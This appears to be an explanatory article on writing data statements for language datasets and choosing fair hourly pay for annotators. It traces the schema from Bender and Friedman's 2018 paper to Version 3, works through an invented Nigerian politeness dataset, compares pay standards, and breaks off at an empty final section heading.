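# Data Statements and Fair Pay for the People Who Label Language Data

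## Who labels language data, and why documentation and pay became issues

A data statement is a written description of a language dataset in which its makers state whose language it contains and who labelled it. Bender and Friedman (2018) proposed the practice in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* for natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds software for handling human language, such as translation programs and chatbots. Most of this software depends on people who read texts and record judgements about them. Since the mid-2000s, hundreds of thousands of people have done this work online, often for a few cents a task. The researchers and companies who used their answers often published little about who they were or what they earned. Describing these workers and paying them fairly are separate duties, but the way researchers and companies organise the work has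 linked them.

### From raw text to labelled data

A dataset is a collection of examples assembled for a purpose, usually to train or test a program. The curator chooses which texts go into it. An annotator then adds something to each text, such as a label, a rating, a transcription, or a written answer. Annotation means both this activity and what the annotator adds. The requester is the researcher or company that posts the work and pays for it. A crowdworker is an annotator who takes short paid tasks through an online platform, usually as an independent contractor. One person can fill several of these roles. For example, a doctoral student who picks the texts and labels the first hundred herself is both curator and annotator, and she becomes a requester when she pays others to label the rest.

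Haber and colleagues (2023) built a dataset for detecting attacks in online comments. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reproduces parts of their paper as an example of thorough reporting. To label 15,000 comments, Haber's team recruited 14 annotators through Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work, tested them on sample questions and trained them to apply written guidelines. Each annotator worked alone and recorded whether a comment contained an attack, whom it targeted and what language it was in. Three annotators read each comment, for a total of 45,000 answers to the main question, or about 3,200 per person.

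In an invented example, three annotators label the comment "You people ruined this neighbourhood." Two mark it as an attack, but the third reads it as a complaint about property developers and does not. In the finished dataset, the comment becomes a row containing its text, target, language and the label "attack", decided by two votes to one. A program can learn from thousands of such rows. In the real project, all three annotators agreed on the attack label for only 49.4% of comments, although they had the same training and guidelines. A dataset with one label per comment leaves out the disagreement on the rest.

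Annotators do more than choose labels. In *Beyond Fair Pay*, Shmueli, Fell and colleagues (2021) sorted the crowdsourced tasks in 703 papers from three leading NLP conferences between 2015 and 2020. Labelling made up 34% of the tasks. Another 43% were evaluation, where workers score a text, often written by a program, for qualities such as fluency or coherence. The remaining 23% were production, where workers write something themselves, such as a photo caption or a question with its answer. Shmueli and colleagues also separate objective labels, which should not depend on the worker (is this word a noun?), from subjective ones, which may depend on the worker's background or opinions (is this tweet sarcastic?).

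### Three sources of annotators and their usual pay

On a crowdsourcing platform, the requester posts a large batch of short tasks with a price on each, and any worker who meets the requester's conditions can take them. Workers are normally paid a piece rate, a fixed sum per item however long it takes. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, for years the largest source of crowdworkers for NLP, the requester approved or rejected each finished task and did not pay for rejected work. Denton, Díaz and colleagues (2021) point out in *Whose Ground Truth?* that the requester kept the data either way. They add that the American minimum wage does not cover crowdworkers, because the law treats them as independent contractors.

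When a client hires a labelling company, the client describes the job and the company recruits, manages and pays the annotators. Hourly pay is common in this arrangement. In *The AI Training Rate Card*, the job board AITraining.jobs counted 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate on December 4, 2026. The client pays only the company, so it may never learn what the annotators received unless it asks.

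The oldest arrangement is to use students and colleagues or to hire specialists directly. Student assistants usually earn an hourly wage, and outside experts an hourly rate or a fee. Colleagues and a paper's own authors draw their ordinary salaries, so their labelling adds no recorded cost to the project, and Kunilovskaya and colleagues code such work as "free" in their audit. In their own project, though, twelve academics, from master's students to professors, labelled 41 papers by hand, and the team estimated the cost of their time at about €6,300.

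These arrangements overlap. Haber and colleagues found their annotators on a freelance platform, then screened and trained them as they would a small in-house team.

### How crowdsourcing took over

Until the 2000s, a researcher who needed a corpus with every word marked as noun, verb or adjective hired trained annotators or linguistics students. In 2005 Amazon opened Mechanical Turk, which Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos called "artificial artificial intelligence" because people would do tasks that computers could not. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) dates NLP's turn to crowdsourcing to a 2008 paper by Snow and colleagues, who showed that the combined answers of several non-experts could match an expert's on a range of language tasks.

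A majority vote among several workers can be more accurate than one worker's answer. If each worker gets a yes-or-no item right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority of three workers is right about 90% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896), and the majority of five about 94%. If an answer costs a few cents, five are still far cheaper than one from a specialist, and they arrive sooner. Shmueli and colleagues attribute the shift from experts and students to mostly crowdworkers to cost, convenience, speed and scale. They counted 59 papers with crowdsourced tasks in 2015 and 180 in 2020, and found that Mechanical Turk supplied the workers for 80% of the tasks.

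Combining workers' votes is reliable only if each item has one right answer and workers do not all make the same mistake. Both assumptions are reasonable for parts of speech. But an item labeled for hate speech or sarcasm may have no single right answer, and workers who share a background may make the same mistakes, which more votes will not correct.

### Unknown judges and low pay

It matters who the workers are, but the platforms gave requesters little reason to find out. Denton and colleagues describe systems that present workers as interchangeable, with requesters choosing them by accuracy scores and seldom by their knowledge or lived experience. They also cite cases where workers' backgrounds changed the result. Waseem found in 2016 that labels informed by feminist and antiracist activists led to better hate speech models. Patton and colleagues compared graduate students with local experts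 on posts by gang-involved young people in Chicago, where reading a post correctly took knowledge of local language and events. Bender and Friedman were also concerned that developers use texts from one population to build technology for another, and that nobody can see the mismatch without documentation.

Researchers were questioning pay on Mechanical Turk by 2011, when Fort and colleagues asked whether it was a gold mine or a coal mine. Later measurements of earnings confirmed suspicions that most workers made very little. *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (Kauffman, 2026) is an account by a worker who joined in 2015, when an illness forced her to work from home, and relied on the site as a full-time job. She writes that a handful of institutions adopted fair-pay guidelines but that the work was typically underpaid, and she rejects the argument that people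 like her had freely chosen the rates.

Documentation and pay are connected because the terms of the work affect the labels. Under a piece rate, a worker who stops to think about a hard item earns less per hour. A worker who fears having work rejected has a reason to give the answer the requester seems to want, and Denton and colleagues cite research in which annotators tried to judge unclear cases from the requester's standpoint. A label made that way records a guess about the requester's opinion. Pay also influences who does the work. Kauffman lists single parents, caregivers and people with disabilities among those to whom this work was marketed, and a pool formed this way is not a cross-section of a language's speakers.

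The size of these effects is much less clear. Denton and colleagues base their argument on a review of other people's research and do not compare labels from well-paid and badly paid workers on the same items. In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, two of 127 free-text answers suggested that workers rely less on chatbots when pay is fair and tasks are meaningful, which is weak evidence at best. Still, a reader who wants to know why a dataset's labels look as they do has reason to ask both who the annotators were and how they worked, and it makes sense to answer both questions in one document. Documentation and fair pay are still separate issues. A requester can pay well and publish nothing, publish an hourly rate that is far too low, or describe the annotators' ages and native languages in detail without mentioning pay.

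### The work in 2026

Most of this history concerns Amazon Mechanical Turk, which has since closed. The site stopped accepting new customers on July 30, 2026, as The Decoder reported in *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"*, and shut permanently on September 30. According to Amazon's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026), the closure also removed the site's workers from two other Amazon services, SageMaker Ground Truth and Augmented AI, which customers used for labelling and human review. Workers had about a month's warning, and most of those Kauffman met heard the news from one another.

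Prolific, which recruits participants for research studies, is the obvious successor to Mechanical Turk for academics. In Velutharambath and colleagues' survey, which ran until March 2026, 53 of the 100 respondents who had collected free text from crowdworkers had used Prolific and 47 had used Mechanical Turk. For commercial work, TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026) lists Scale AI and Mercor among the newer competitors, which focus on training and evaluating AI systems.

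Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind today's chatbots, now do much of the simple labelling. In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, Haman (2026) had 59 models sort 1,000 short posts about academic research into five categories, such as praise, critique and sarcasm. The best of the cheap models agreed with the reference labels 97–99% of the time, and several could label 50,000 posts for a few dollars. These figures somewhat overstate the models' ability, because two LLMs wrote the posts and Haman kept only those that three leading LLMs labelled the same way, which removed the borderline cases. But the cost is so low that a requester with a simple task now needs a reason to hire people.

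Haman's review of earlier studies lists low-resource languages (those with little digital text), legal reasoning and ethnographic coding as areas where language models fell short. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) cites work in which small changes to the instructions changed the models' labels. Several of these results date from 2023 and 2024, and current models are far stronger, so the list has probably shrunk. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) gives medical coding and legal triage as applications that still depend on large datasets with expert labels.

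Crowdworkers use the models too. Of the 100 experienced researchers in the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 44 had noticed LLM-written answers in their data, and a requester who pays for human judgement and gets a chatbot's has wasted the money. That is one plausible reason why researchers have turned to people they know. Kunilovskaya and colleagues used an LLM to extract the details of 2,667 annotation tasks from papers at the main NLP conferences, and found a large change in who does the work:

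| Who annotated | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 46.7% | 25.0% |
| A named group outside the crowd (students, experts, assistants) | 32.2% | 53.1% |
| The authors | 6.7% | 10.5% |
| A mixture | 1.3% | 3.1% |
| Paper does not identify them | 13.1% | 8.3% |

Over the same years, the share of tasks with highly expert annotators rose from 19.2% to 37.2%. Recruitment and expertise were among the details the human checkers agreed on least, so the exact percentages should be read with some caution, though errors could produce a shift this large only if they differed between the two periods. Crowdsourcing's share fell even though the number of crowdsourced tasks in the sample grew from 358 to 476, because the sample as a whole more than doubled.

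AI companies have also turned to experts. Bloomberg Law's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) describes Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing recruiting bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors, some for hundreds of dollars an hour. By April 2026, Mercor was placing tens of thousands of experts in part-time contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026). Journalists do this work too. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* compares it to editing, since they judge whether a text is clear, accurate and well structured.

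Expertise does not guarantee good pay. In early December 2026, the median advertised rate for law, medicine and finance roles open to US residents was $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 an hour at Volga Partners, according to AITraining.jobs.

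## How to write a data statement

A dataset usually outlasts the project that produced it. Other people download it, train software on it and use that software for purposes the dataset's makers never considered. By then nobody can ask the annotators who they were or the curator why half the texts were left out, so the makers have to write these things down while they still know them.

### The argument of the 2018 paper

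Bender and Friedman call a computer system biased when it discriminates systematically and unfairly against some people in favour of others. An unfair error that affects people at random is not bias in this sense, and neither is a consistent difference that harms nobody.

"Data Statements for Natural Language Processing" sorts bias by its source. Pre-existing bias comes from society and enters a system with the texts. Speer showed in 2017 that a program for scoring reviews rated Mexican restaurants lower than others with similar star ratings, because the general web text behind it linked the word "Mexican" with negative words. Technical bias comes from engineering decisions that look neutral, such as the order in which an algorithm processes its data. Emergent bias appears when people use a system in a setting it was not designed for. Speech recognition, for example, works better for speakers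 who resemble the people in its training data.

Bender and Friedman illustrate emergent bias with an invented case. An American university builds a program that scans tweets for early signs of infectious disease, and it works well in the Upper Midwest. A hospital in Abuja, Nigeria, adopts the program, and the university sets it up to read local tweets. The hospital's doctors begin ordering unnecessary tests, and the program does badly at spotting local health trends. After a long investigation, the developers trace the fault to a third-party component that identifies each tweet's language. Its makers had trained it only on highly edited British and American English, so it classed most of the relevant tweets from Abuja as "not English" and the system discarded them at the first step. With a data statement for that component, the hospital's IT staff could have seen the mismatch and asked for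 a replacement before doctors relied on the results.

A data statement helps only if somebody reads it and acts on it. Bender and Friedman accept this, and say that data statements alone do not solve the problem of bias. Their model is medical research, where reports of clinical trials describe who took part so that a physician can judge whether the results apply to a particular patient. NLP had no such habit. In surveys of two conferences, in 2009 and 2015, between 33% and 81% of papers did not name the language they studied, which always appeared to be English.

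The 2018 schema has nine parts, and authors fill in each one in prose:

- Curation Rationale: which texts the curators chose, and why.
- Language Variety: a standard language code and a description in words, such as "English as spoken in Palo Alto, California".
- Speaker Demographic: the age, gender, race or ethnicity, native language and socioeconomic status of the people whose language the dataset contains, how many there are, and whether any have disordered speech.
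- Annotator Demographic: the age, gender, race or ethnicity, native language, socioeconomic status and relevant training of the annotators and of whoever wrote their guidelines.
- Speech Situation: the time and place, the intended audience, and whether people were speaking or writing, spontaneously or from a script.
- Text Characteristics: genre and topic.
- Recording Quality: for audio and video.
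- Other: anything else a reader needs.
- Provenance Appendix: the data statements of any older datasets that went into the new one.

None of the nine parts of a data statement covers pay. Socioeconomic status comes closest, but it describes the annotator's position in society, and a middle-class annotator can still earn two dollars an hour on a task.

### The paper's own example

Bender and Friedman tried out the schema on about 19,000 tweets that Waseem and Hovy had collected to study automatic hate speech detection. The labels came from crowdworkers and the activists in Waseem's 2016 study, who are described in the statement as experts.

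The Curation Rationale alone would change how a careful developer uses this dataset. The curators found the tweets by searching for contentious terms, many of them suggested by members of feminist Facebook groups, and by collecting the timelines of people who often used those terms. About 23% of the tweets are reactions to one Australian television show, *My Kitchen Rules*. The racist tweets are mostly about Islam, so a program trained on them gets few examples of other kinds of racism.

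The statement is also detailed about the 16 experts. They were 13 women and three men aged 20 to 40, with an informal training in critical race theory and gender studies that came from years of activism. Twelve gave Danish as their only native language, and just one listed English at all. So the people who knew most about sexism were, nearly all of them, reading Australian and American slang in a second language. A user of the labels needs to know both facts. (The statement also sorts the experts by class, but those figures add up to 14, which leaves two people unaccounted for.)

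The 1,065 crowdworkers came through a platform called CrowdFlower, mostly from Europe, South America and North America. Bender and Friedman knew only the workers' countries of residence, not their ages, genders, native languages or training. They had the same problem with their second example, 49 interviews with staff of the International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda. Friedman had worked on that project, but the team had sent the recordings to a transcription company and knew nothing about the people who typed them.

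Bender and Friedman wrote both statements after the fact. The tweets date from 2013 to 2015, and Waseem supplied the details in conversations in early 2018. Reconstructing a statement years later is risky because memories fade, curators move on, and guesses slip in among the facts. The statement for the tweets describes most of the people who wrote them as people who "likely identify as white", based partly on the curators' impressions. Bender and Friedman argue that an incomplete statement is still worth having if its writers mark the gaps, and the account of the search terms supports this. But nobody can now ask the 1,065 crowdworkers how old they were, so a project that wants to describe its annotators has to ask them while they are working.

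### From nine parts to seventeen

Version 2 of the schema grew out of a three-day online workshop in May 2020, where 38 people from 16 countries drafted statements for 29 datasets (McMillan-Major, Bender and Friedman, 2024, *Data Statements*). Just over half of the datasets were in English, and the other languages included Basque, Javanese and Yoruba. Participants took turns as writer and interviewer. The interviewer turned each part of the schema into a question, and the writer drafted the dataset's statement.

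The organisers then read the drafts to see where people had struggled. Many had put introductory information in the Curation Rationale because it came first, so Version 2 opens with a Header and an Executive Summary. Others had used Recording Quality to report errors in scanned text and dead links, so Version 2 renames it Capture Quality and broadens it to cover any loss between the original language and the stored file. A comparison with datasheets, a form for datasets of every kind, filled further gaps. The resulting guide, published in 2021, has 15 elements.

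Version 3 came out of McMillan-Major's doctoral research on how Deaf and Indigenous communities want outsiders to treat their languages. *Language Dataset Documentation Design* (McMillan-Major, 2023) analysed 35 documents from six regions of the world, mostly ethical guidelines and data licences written by the communities themselves, and coded 3,355 sentences for the values they expressed. Guidelines for signed languages most often stressed proper credit and diligence, which includes learning the language before studying it. Documents about spoken languages more often stressed support for the community's own research, shared benefits and prior rights. These counts are shaky, because when Bender independently coded four of the documents, the two researchers agreed only modestly (a Cohen's kappa of 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The changes to the schema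 depend less on the counts than on what communities had explicitly asked for.

Several of those requests are now in the schema. "Speaker" became "language user", since signers do not speak. The community decides which demographic categories fit its members. Authors say whether they went through any community-run ethical review. Distribution and Maintenance became separate elements because communities wanted to settle, before anyone collected data, who would hold it and who could use it. One group from Oceania that wrote a licence for its data argued that simply open-sourcing the data would let others colonise the group digitally.

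McMillan-Major is frank about the limits of this work. All the documents were public and nearly all were in English, so communities with oral rules, or rules in other languages, had little influence on the result. She spoke to a handful of experts but did not have time to develop the schema jointly with a community. McMillan-Major and Bender (2024), in *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements*, refined it into the current version:

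| Version 3 element | Origin |
|---|---|
| 1 Header | Added in Version 2 |
| 2 Executive Summary | Added in Version 2, from the 2018 short form |
| 3 Curation Rationale | 2018 |
| 4 Documentation for Source Datasets | 2018, as Provenance Appendix |
| 5 Language Varieties | 2018 |
| 6 Language User Demographic | 2018, as Speaker Demographic |
| 7 Annotator Demographic | 2018 |
| 8 Linguistic Situation and Text Characteristics | 2018, as two parts |
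| 9 Preprocessing and Data Formatting | Added in Version 2 |
| 10 Capture Quality | 2018, as Recording Quality |
| 11 Limitations | Added in Version 2 |
| 12 Metadata | Added in Version 2 |
| 13 Disclosure and Ethical Review | Added in Version 2 |
| 14 Distribution | Added in Version 3 |
| 15 Maintenance | Added in Version 3 |
| 16 Other | 2018 |
| 17 Glossary | Added in Version 2 |

### An invented project

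Suppose a team at a US university wants to know whether software that scores politeness, trained mostly on American text, gives sensible scores for Nigerian English. The project is invented, but its problems are common. The team plans to collect 2,000 messages from the public pages of an online marketplace in Nigeria, where strangers haggle over phones and furniture. Twelve crowdworkers living in Nigeria will rate the messages from 1 (very rude) to 5 (very polite). Three of them will rate each message, for a total of 6,000 ratings, or 500 per person. Two linguists, one Nigerian and one American, will write the guidelines.

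The team wants annotators in Nigeria because norms of politeness vary by place. An American might find "Good evening sir, kindly assist" stiff or even sarcastic, while a Nigerian reader sees ordinary courtesy. The team starts its data statement before collecting any messages.

### The texts and the people who wrote them

Readers use the Curation Rationale to work out what other texts a system trained on the data could handle. "A corpus of 2,000 messages for politeness research" is a weak answer, because it leaves out how the team chose them. The team drafts this instead:

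> The dataset is for testing politeness-scoring software on Nigerian English. It will contain 2,000 messages between buyers and sellers on the public pages of one Nigerian online marketplace. The team will draw them at random from all messages of 5 to 60 words posted in one year, after removing advertisements and duplicates. The team will not search for polite or rude words, so very rude messages may be rare. Each data instance is a message with its three ratings.

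The fourth sentence tells a reader how this dataset differs from the hate speech tweets, whose curators went looking for offensive language.

The "Documentation for Source Datasets" section of a data statement is for projects that build on existing data. Authors link to the statement for each immediate source and include enough detail that their own statement still makes sense if a link breaks. They also check that the original consent covers the new use. The marketplace messages don't come from an earlier dataset, so the team states that in this section.

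For Language Varieties, "English" is a poor answer, and the Abuja case shows what it can cost. McMillan-Major and Bender consider even "American English" too vague and suggest "Northeastern American English" where that is accurate. They keep the 2018 pairing of a code with a description in words:

> The messages are in Nigerian English (en-NG), as people write it informally online. Most writers probably speak at least one other Nigerian language. Some messages will mix in Nigerian Pidgin (pcm) or Yoruba (yo), and the team will report the share that do.

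Under Linguistic Situation and Text Characteristics, authors say when and where people produced the language, for whom, and in what genre. Writing only "social media posts" would omit the important fact that the haggling takes place in public. A seller who knows other customers are watching may be more courteous than in a private chat.

Language User Demographic is the hardest of these elements to fill in for found data, meaning text that people wrote for their own purposes. The marketplace does not publish its users' ages or first languages. McMillan-Major and Bender advise against inferring labels with software, which would include guessing gender or ethnic group from usernames, even though many Nigerian names point to a particular group. When nobody can ask the writers, they prefer estimates from surveys of a relevant population, such as the site's users. If the team finds no survey, the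 statement can say that the writers' age, gender, first language and social class are unknown, and give the number of accounts the messages come from.

### The annotators

McMillan-Major and Bender see two uses for the Annotator Demographic section. Readers can use it to judge whether the labels suit their purpose. The project can use it to look for annotators who resemble the language users or, if it cannot find any, to write guidelines that allow for the difference.

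In Version 3, authors report first languages, in the plural, and proficiency as separate facts. Many papers instead describe annotators as "native English speakers recruited online", which would be misleading for this project. Many Nigerians have used English since childhood alongside another first language and would hesitate over the word "native", so a platform filter for native speakers might screen out the people the team needs. American racial categories would also reveal little, since almost every annotator in Nigeria would tick the same box.

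One objection to demographic labels is that they do not carry over from one culture to another, so Version 3 recommends taking categories from the community. The team's Nigerian linguist draws up the questions with colleagues in Lagos and Kano. They advise asking about first language and dropping the question about ethnic group, which some applicants might take as a sign that the job is going to a favoured group. However, Bender and Friedman hoped that researchers would one day compare statements across the field to find the populations that NLP leaves out, and this becomes harder when projects choose their own categories. Language codes remain comparable because everybody uses the same list.

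With invented figures standing in for whoever eventually signs up, the finished element might read:

> Twelve crowdworkers living in Nigeria rated 500 messages each (dates to be added). They reported their own demographic details and could skip any question. The seven women and five men were 22 to 47 years old. Their first languages were Yoruba (5), Igbo (3) and other Nigerian languages (4). All used English daily at work or in study, and most had a university degree. None had training in linguistics. Each completed a practice round. The team did not ask about ethnic group, religion or income. Two linguists, one Nigerian and one American, wrote the guidelines.

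The dates belong in the data statement because the meaning of demographic labels changes over time. A sentence on what the team did not ask also belongs there, since a reader could otherwise mistake the omission for an oversight.

"Other Nigerian languages (4)" is deliberately imprecise. If the statement listed one Tiv speaker in a group of 12, former colleagues could recognise that person. The hate speech statement reports one South Asian expert and one native speaker of Arabic and Danish among 16 feminist activists, most of them native Danish speakers. People in that circle could probably name both, and someone who labels hate speech may have good reason not to want that known. Bender and Friedman suggest asking annotators for permission to collect and publish such details, and giving ranges instead of exact values. McMillan-Major and Bender add that authors should report demographics for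 the dataset as a whole, without linking them to individuals.

That last piece of advice protects annotators but limits research. If the published file does not show which ratings came from Yoruba speakers, other researchers cannot check whether Yoruba and Igbo speakers disagree about politeness. The team could run that comparison and report the result without releasing the individual records. But it would learn very little from groups of five and three people, which is a reason to recruit more annotators if the question matters.

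Some projects now use a language model to supply part of the labels. For these projects, McMillan-Major and Bender want authors to describe, as far as possible, the people behind the model's training data. An outside team cannot do this for a commercial chatbot trained on a large part of the web, so an honest data statement gives the model's name and version, the instructions it received, and a note that the demographics are unknown.

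### Processing, quality and limitations

Under Preprocessing and Data Formatting, authors list every change to the texts in order, name the tools and their versions, and say whether the raw data is available. "We cleaned and anonymised the messages" leaves out decisions that can alter the labels. For example, if a script turns "Aunty Ngozi, please reduce the price" into "NAME, please reduce the price", it deletes the respectful title too, and the message will look blunter than it was. A good entry would specify that the script removes names and phone numbers but keeps titles. McMillan-Major and Bender raise a similar problem with signed languages, where blurring a face to protect the signer can remove part of the language itself.

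Capture Quality covers faults in data collection. For example, if the team's download tool cut messages off at a certain length or failed for a week in March, the team should report it here.

A useful Limitations entry names a specific weakness and its likely effect, such as "Few of the annotators come from northern Nigeria, so the ratings may not match what readers there find polite." Authors can easily fall back on boilerplate like "The dataset may contain biases," which is true of every dataset. McMillan-Major and Bender recommend writing down each difficulty when it happens, and what the team did about it. Ideally, authors should list foreseeable problems even earlier, while the team can still prevent them. If the team in this example had noticed the shortage of northern annotators during planning, it could have advertised for them there.

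### Pay, consent and ethical review

Version 3 covers pay under Disclosure and Ethical Review and under Metadata, not in the element that describes the annotators. Under Disclosure and Ethical Review, authors give the source of funding, any approval by an ethics review board, the consent process, conflicts of interest and, if annotators or language users were paid, how the authors set the rates. Under Metadata, authors link to documents about the annotation, which McMillan-Major and Bender suggest should cover annotator compensation, measures to protect annotators' anonymity, and any automatic labelling. They also suggest linking to the annotation guidelines and to quality figures, such as how often annotators agreed.

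An author could follow these instructions without saying how much workers were paid. "We based pay on the platform's recommended rate" gives the basis for the rate but not the amount. The amount may be in a linked document, but the link may stop working. McMillan-Major and Bender's general advice for long outside documents is to summarise them in the statement and point to the full version. Applied to pay, this advice would put the hourly figure in the statement, next to the reasoning behind it.

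The politeness team's draft has a gap in the same place:

> A university research grant (number to be added) funds this project. The university's ethics review board handles the ethical review (decision to be added), and the team has also asked the Nigerian linguist's university for a review. Annotators give written consent online, but the team does not ask the people who wrote the messages for consent. The team knows of no conflicts of interest. Before recruitment starts, the team will add the hourly pay rate and explain how it chose that rate.

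The second request for review follows Version 3's recommendation that authors say whether they engaged with review processes local to the communities in the data. An American review board, for example, may know little about what is sensitive in Nigeria. Authors at institutions without a review process state that none was available.

The line for pay in a data statement is useful even before the team fills it in. If the team has to explain its rate in public, it needs a reason for that rate before it posts the first task.

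### After publication

In the distribution section, authors say who can get the data, how, and under what licence. They decide this early because annotators and language users should know about it when they consent. The decision also affects what the team can collect. Even with usernames removed from the marketplace messages, anyone can paste a distinctive sentence into a search engine and find the person who posted it. The team therefore plans to share the messages only with researchers who sign an agreement not to identify the writers.

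Under Maintenance, authors name a contact, say where users can report errors, and describe how people can have their data removed. Authors often list a doctoral student's email address, which is a weak choice because the student will soon graduate. A university archive or a shared address lasts longer.

The remaining elements are quick to write. The Header gives the title, the people responsible, a citation, and separate version numbers for the dataset and the statement, so readers can tell whether the two still match. The Other section covers anything that doesn't fit elsewhere, such as a warning about distressing content. The Glossary defines technical and local terms for outsiders, who may include lawyers, regulators and members of the communities concerned. McMillan-Major and Bender suggest asking someone outside the project which words need an entry.

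### The order of work

Authors can write the elements in any order, and McMillan-Major and Bender recommend drafting as many as possible before collecting data. Some information is available only for a short time. For example, the team can ask annotators about their first languages in the sign-up form, but it has to decide on the question beforehand, consult people who know which categories make sense, and leave time for ethics review. When the design changes, the team revises the matching element. If it drops the 60-word limit on messages halfway through, it updates the Curation Rationale the same day.

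A data statement should list unknown facts and mark them as unknown. McMillan-Major and Bender insist that missing information is no reason to give up on writing one.

Once there is a full draft, they recommend using the interview from the 2020 workshop. Someone from outside the project asks about each element in turn, which shows the team what it has left unclear. For example, the outsider might ask whether annotators saw each message alone or with the reply before it. This matters a great deal for judging politeness, but the team may not have thought to write it down. Finally, the team checks for wording that might demean the people in the data, such as "broken English" for messages in Pidgin. It then publishes the statement with the dataset, in the language of the data and in any more widely spoken language that readers need.

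All this takes time, and authors have objected to that from the start. Bender and Friedman estimated two to three hours of writing for someone who already has the information, based on their two examples and a schema of nine parts. A statement with 17 elements presumably takes longer. The workshop participants had six hours of meetings plus homework, some of it spent on discussion, and the organisers hoped that each team would leave with at least a solid draft. Collecting the demographic information takes more time, as does ethical review for projects that would otherwise have skipped it. Bender and Friedman also worried that a compulsory form would shut out researchers from under-represented regions. In support of documentation, McMillan-Major cites a study by Sambasivan and colleagues of 53 machine learning projects in India, Africa and the United States, in which poor documentation contributed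 to later problems in 20% of cases. The study did not test data statements, and McMillan-Major and colleagues list whether statements reduce bias as an open question.

Several people have suggested automating the writing of data statements. McMillan-Major and colleagues oppose this because they think writing a good statement requires engaging with the data, and automation distances writers from it. Their argument is strongest for elements that record reasons and judgements, such as the Curation Rationale and the Limitations. It is weaker for a list of preprocessing steps, which a program could extract from the team's code and a person could check. A program cannot supply information the team never collected, such as annotators' ages.

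The Executive Summary comes last, although it stands second in the finished document. It runs to between 60 and 100 words, and authors repeat it, with a link to the full statement, in any paper that uses the dataset. McMillan-Major and Bender recommend leaving out comparisons with other datasets, so that the summary still makes sense in 20 years. The politeness team's version has 88 words:

> This dataset contains 2,000 informal messages from a Nigerian online marketplace, each with three politeness ratings on a five-point scale. It is for testing whether software that scores politeness works on Nigerian English. The messages are in Nigerian English (en-NG), and some include Nigerian Pidgin (pcm) or Yoruba (yo). Twelve crowdworkers living in Nigeria rated the messages. All are fluent in English, and most have Yoruba or Igbo as a first language. The age, gender and first language of the people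 who wrote the messages are unknown.

The required minimum is a sentence on the dataset's purpose, language varieties and size. Although it isn't required, the team also mentions the annotators, because the ratings are the reason the dataset exists and many readers will never open the full statement.

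## Choosing a fair hourly rate

In its draft data statement, the politeness team promises an hourly rate and an explanation of how it chose that rate. Minimum-wage rules seldom cover crowdworkers, so the team has to pick its own standard. The standards that researchers use give rates from about 30 cents to $25 an hour for the same work.

To compare them, the team must estimate how long the job takes. It assumes 30 seconds per message, so the 6,000 ratings would take 50 hours, or a little over four hours for each of the 12 annotators.

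### Four standards

The market rate is what other requesters pay for similar work. *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara, Adams and colleagues, 2017) recorded 2,676 workers doing 3.8 million tasks. The median worker earned about $2 an hour, and only 4% earned more than $7.25, the US federal minimum wage. The average requester paid more than $11, but low-paying requesters posted far more of the work. A researcher could therefore use the same data to defend either $2 or $11 as the market rate. For rarer skills, there may be little comparable work to base a rate on. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a test of cultural knowledge about Southeast Asia, paid native speakers, most of them students at local universities, $17 an hour, which the paper describes as above the typical rate for comparable work.

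Some platforms set a minimum hourly rate. Prolific requires researchers to pay at least £6 or $8 and recommends £9 or $12. If participants take so long that a study's average pay falls below the minimum, Prolific flags the study and the researcher has to top up the payments. The minimum was £5 or $6.50 from 2014 until April 2022, when Haycraft Mee (2022) announced the increase on the company's blog and mentioned the rising cost of living. It has not changed since, although prices have gone up. Haycraft Mee also wrote that Prolific does not intend to be participants' main source of income.

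Researchers sometimes justify their pay by citing the platform's recommended rate, but that rate can be lower than the minimum wage where annotators live. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), an experiment on labelling text with help from a language model, paid Prolific's recommended $12 an hour and noted that this was 1.6 times the US minimum. But it also recruited in the UK, where the minimum for employees is higher. *SOTOPIA-π* (2024), which presents a method for training chatbots in social skills, put the UK minimum at $14.50 and paid its British annotators bonuses to reach it. Since April 2026 the UK minimum has been £12.71 for workers aged 21 and over, well above the £9 that Prolific recommends.

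The legal minimum wage has the advantage that a government sets it, not the party paying. But it can be badly out of date. The US federal minimum has been $7.25 since 2009, while California's is $16.90 in 2026. *What's Mine becomes Yours* (2024), a study of paraphrase in news interviews, reports paying American participants a median of $11.41 an hour. This was above the federal minimum, as the paper says, but below California's. Nigeria's government set its minimum at ₦70,000 a month in July 2024, with a review due after three years. For a 40-hour week, that is about ₦400 an hour, or 30 US cents.

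A living wage is an estimate of what people need to earn, based on prices. Estimators usually add up the monthly cost of food, housing and other necessities for a typical family, allow something for emergencies, and divide the total by the number of earners. The result depends on which city and family they choose, and many places have no published estimate. *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022), a set of questions for documenting crowdsourced annotation, advises requesters to keep in mind that a legal minimum may fall short of a living wage.

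The politeness team asks its Nigerian linguist to work out a living wage. The linguist estimates that a modest life for a family in Lagos costs ₦600,000 a month, shared between 1.5 earners (the project and both figures are invented). Each earner then needs ₦400,000 a month, or about $1.70 an hour.

The Scottish Government's *Research* guidance on paying study participants sets the Real Living Wage, a voluntary British rate based on living costs, as the minimum payment, and adds that it is not a starting point. Its reviewers had found that every existing payment they looked at was already higher, so a researcher who treated the minimum as the going rate would have been cutting people's pay.

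### What each standard gives

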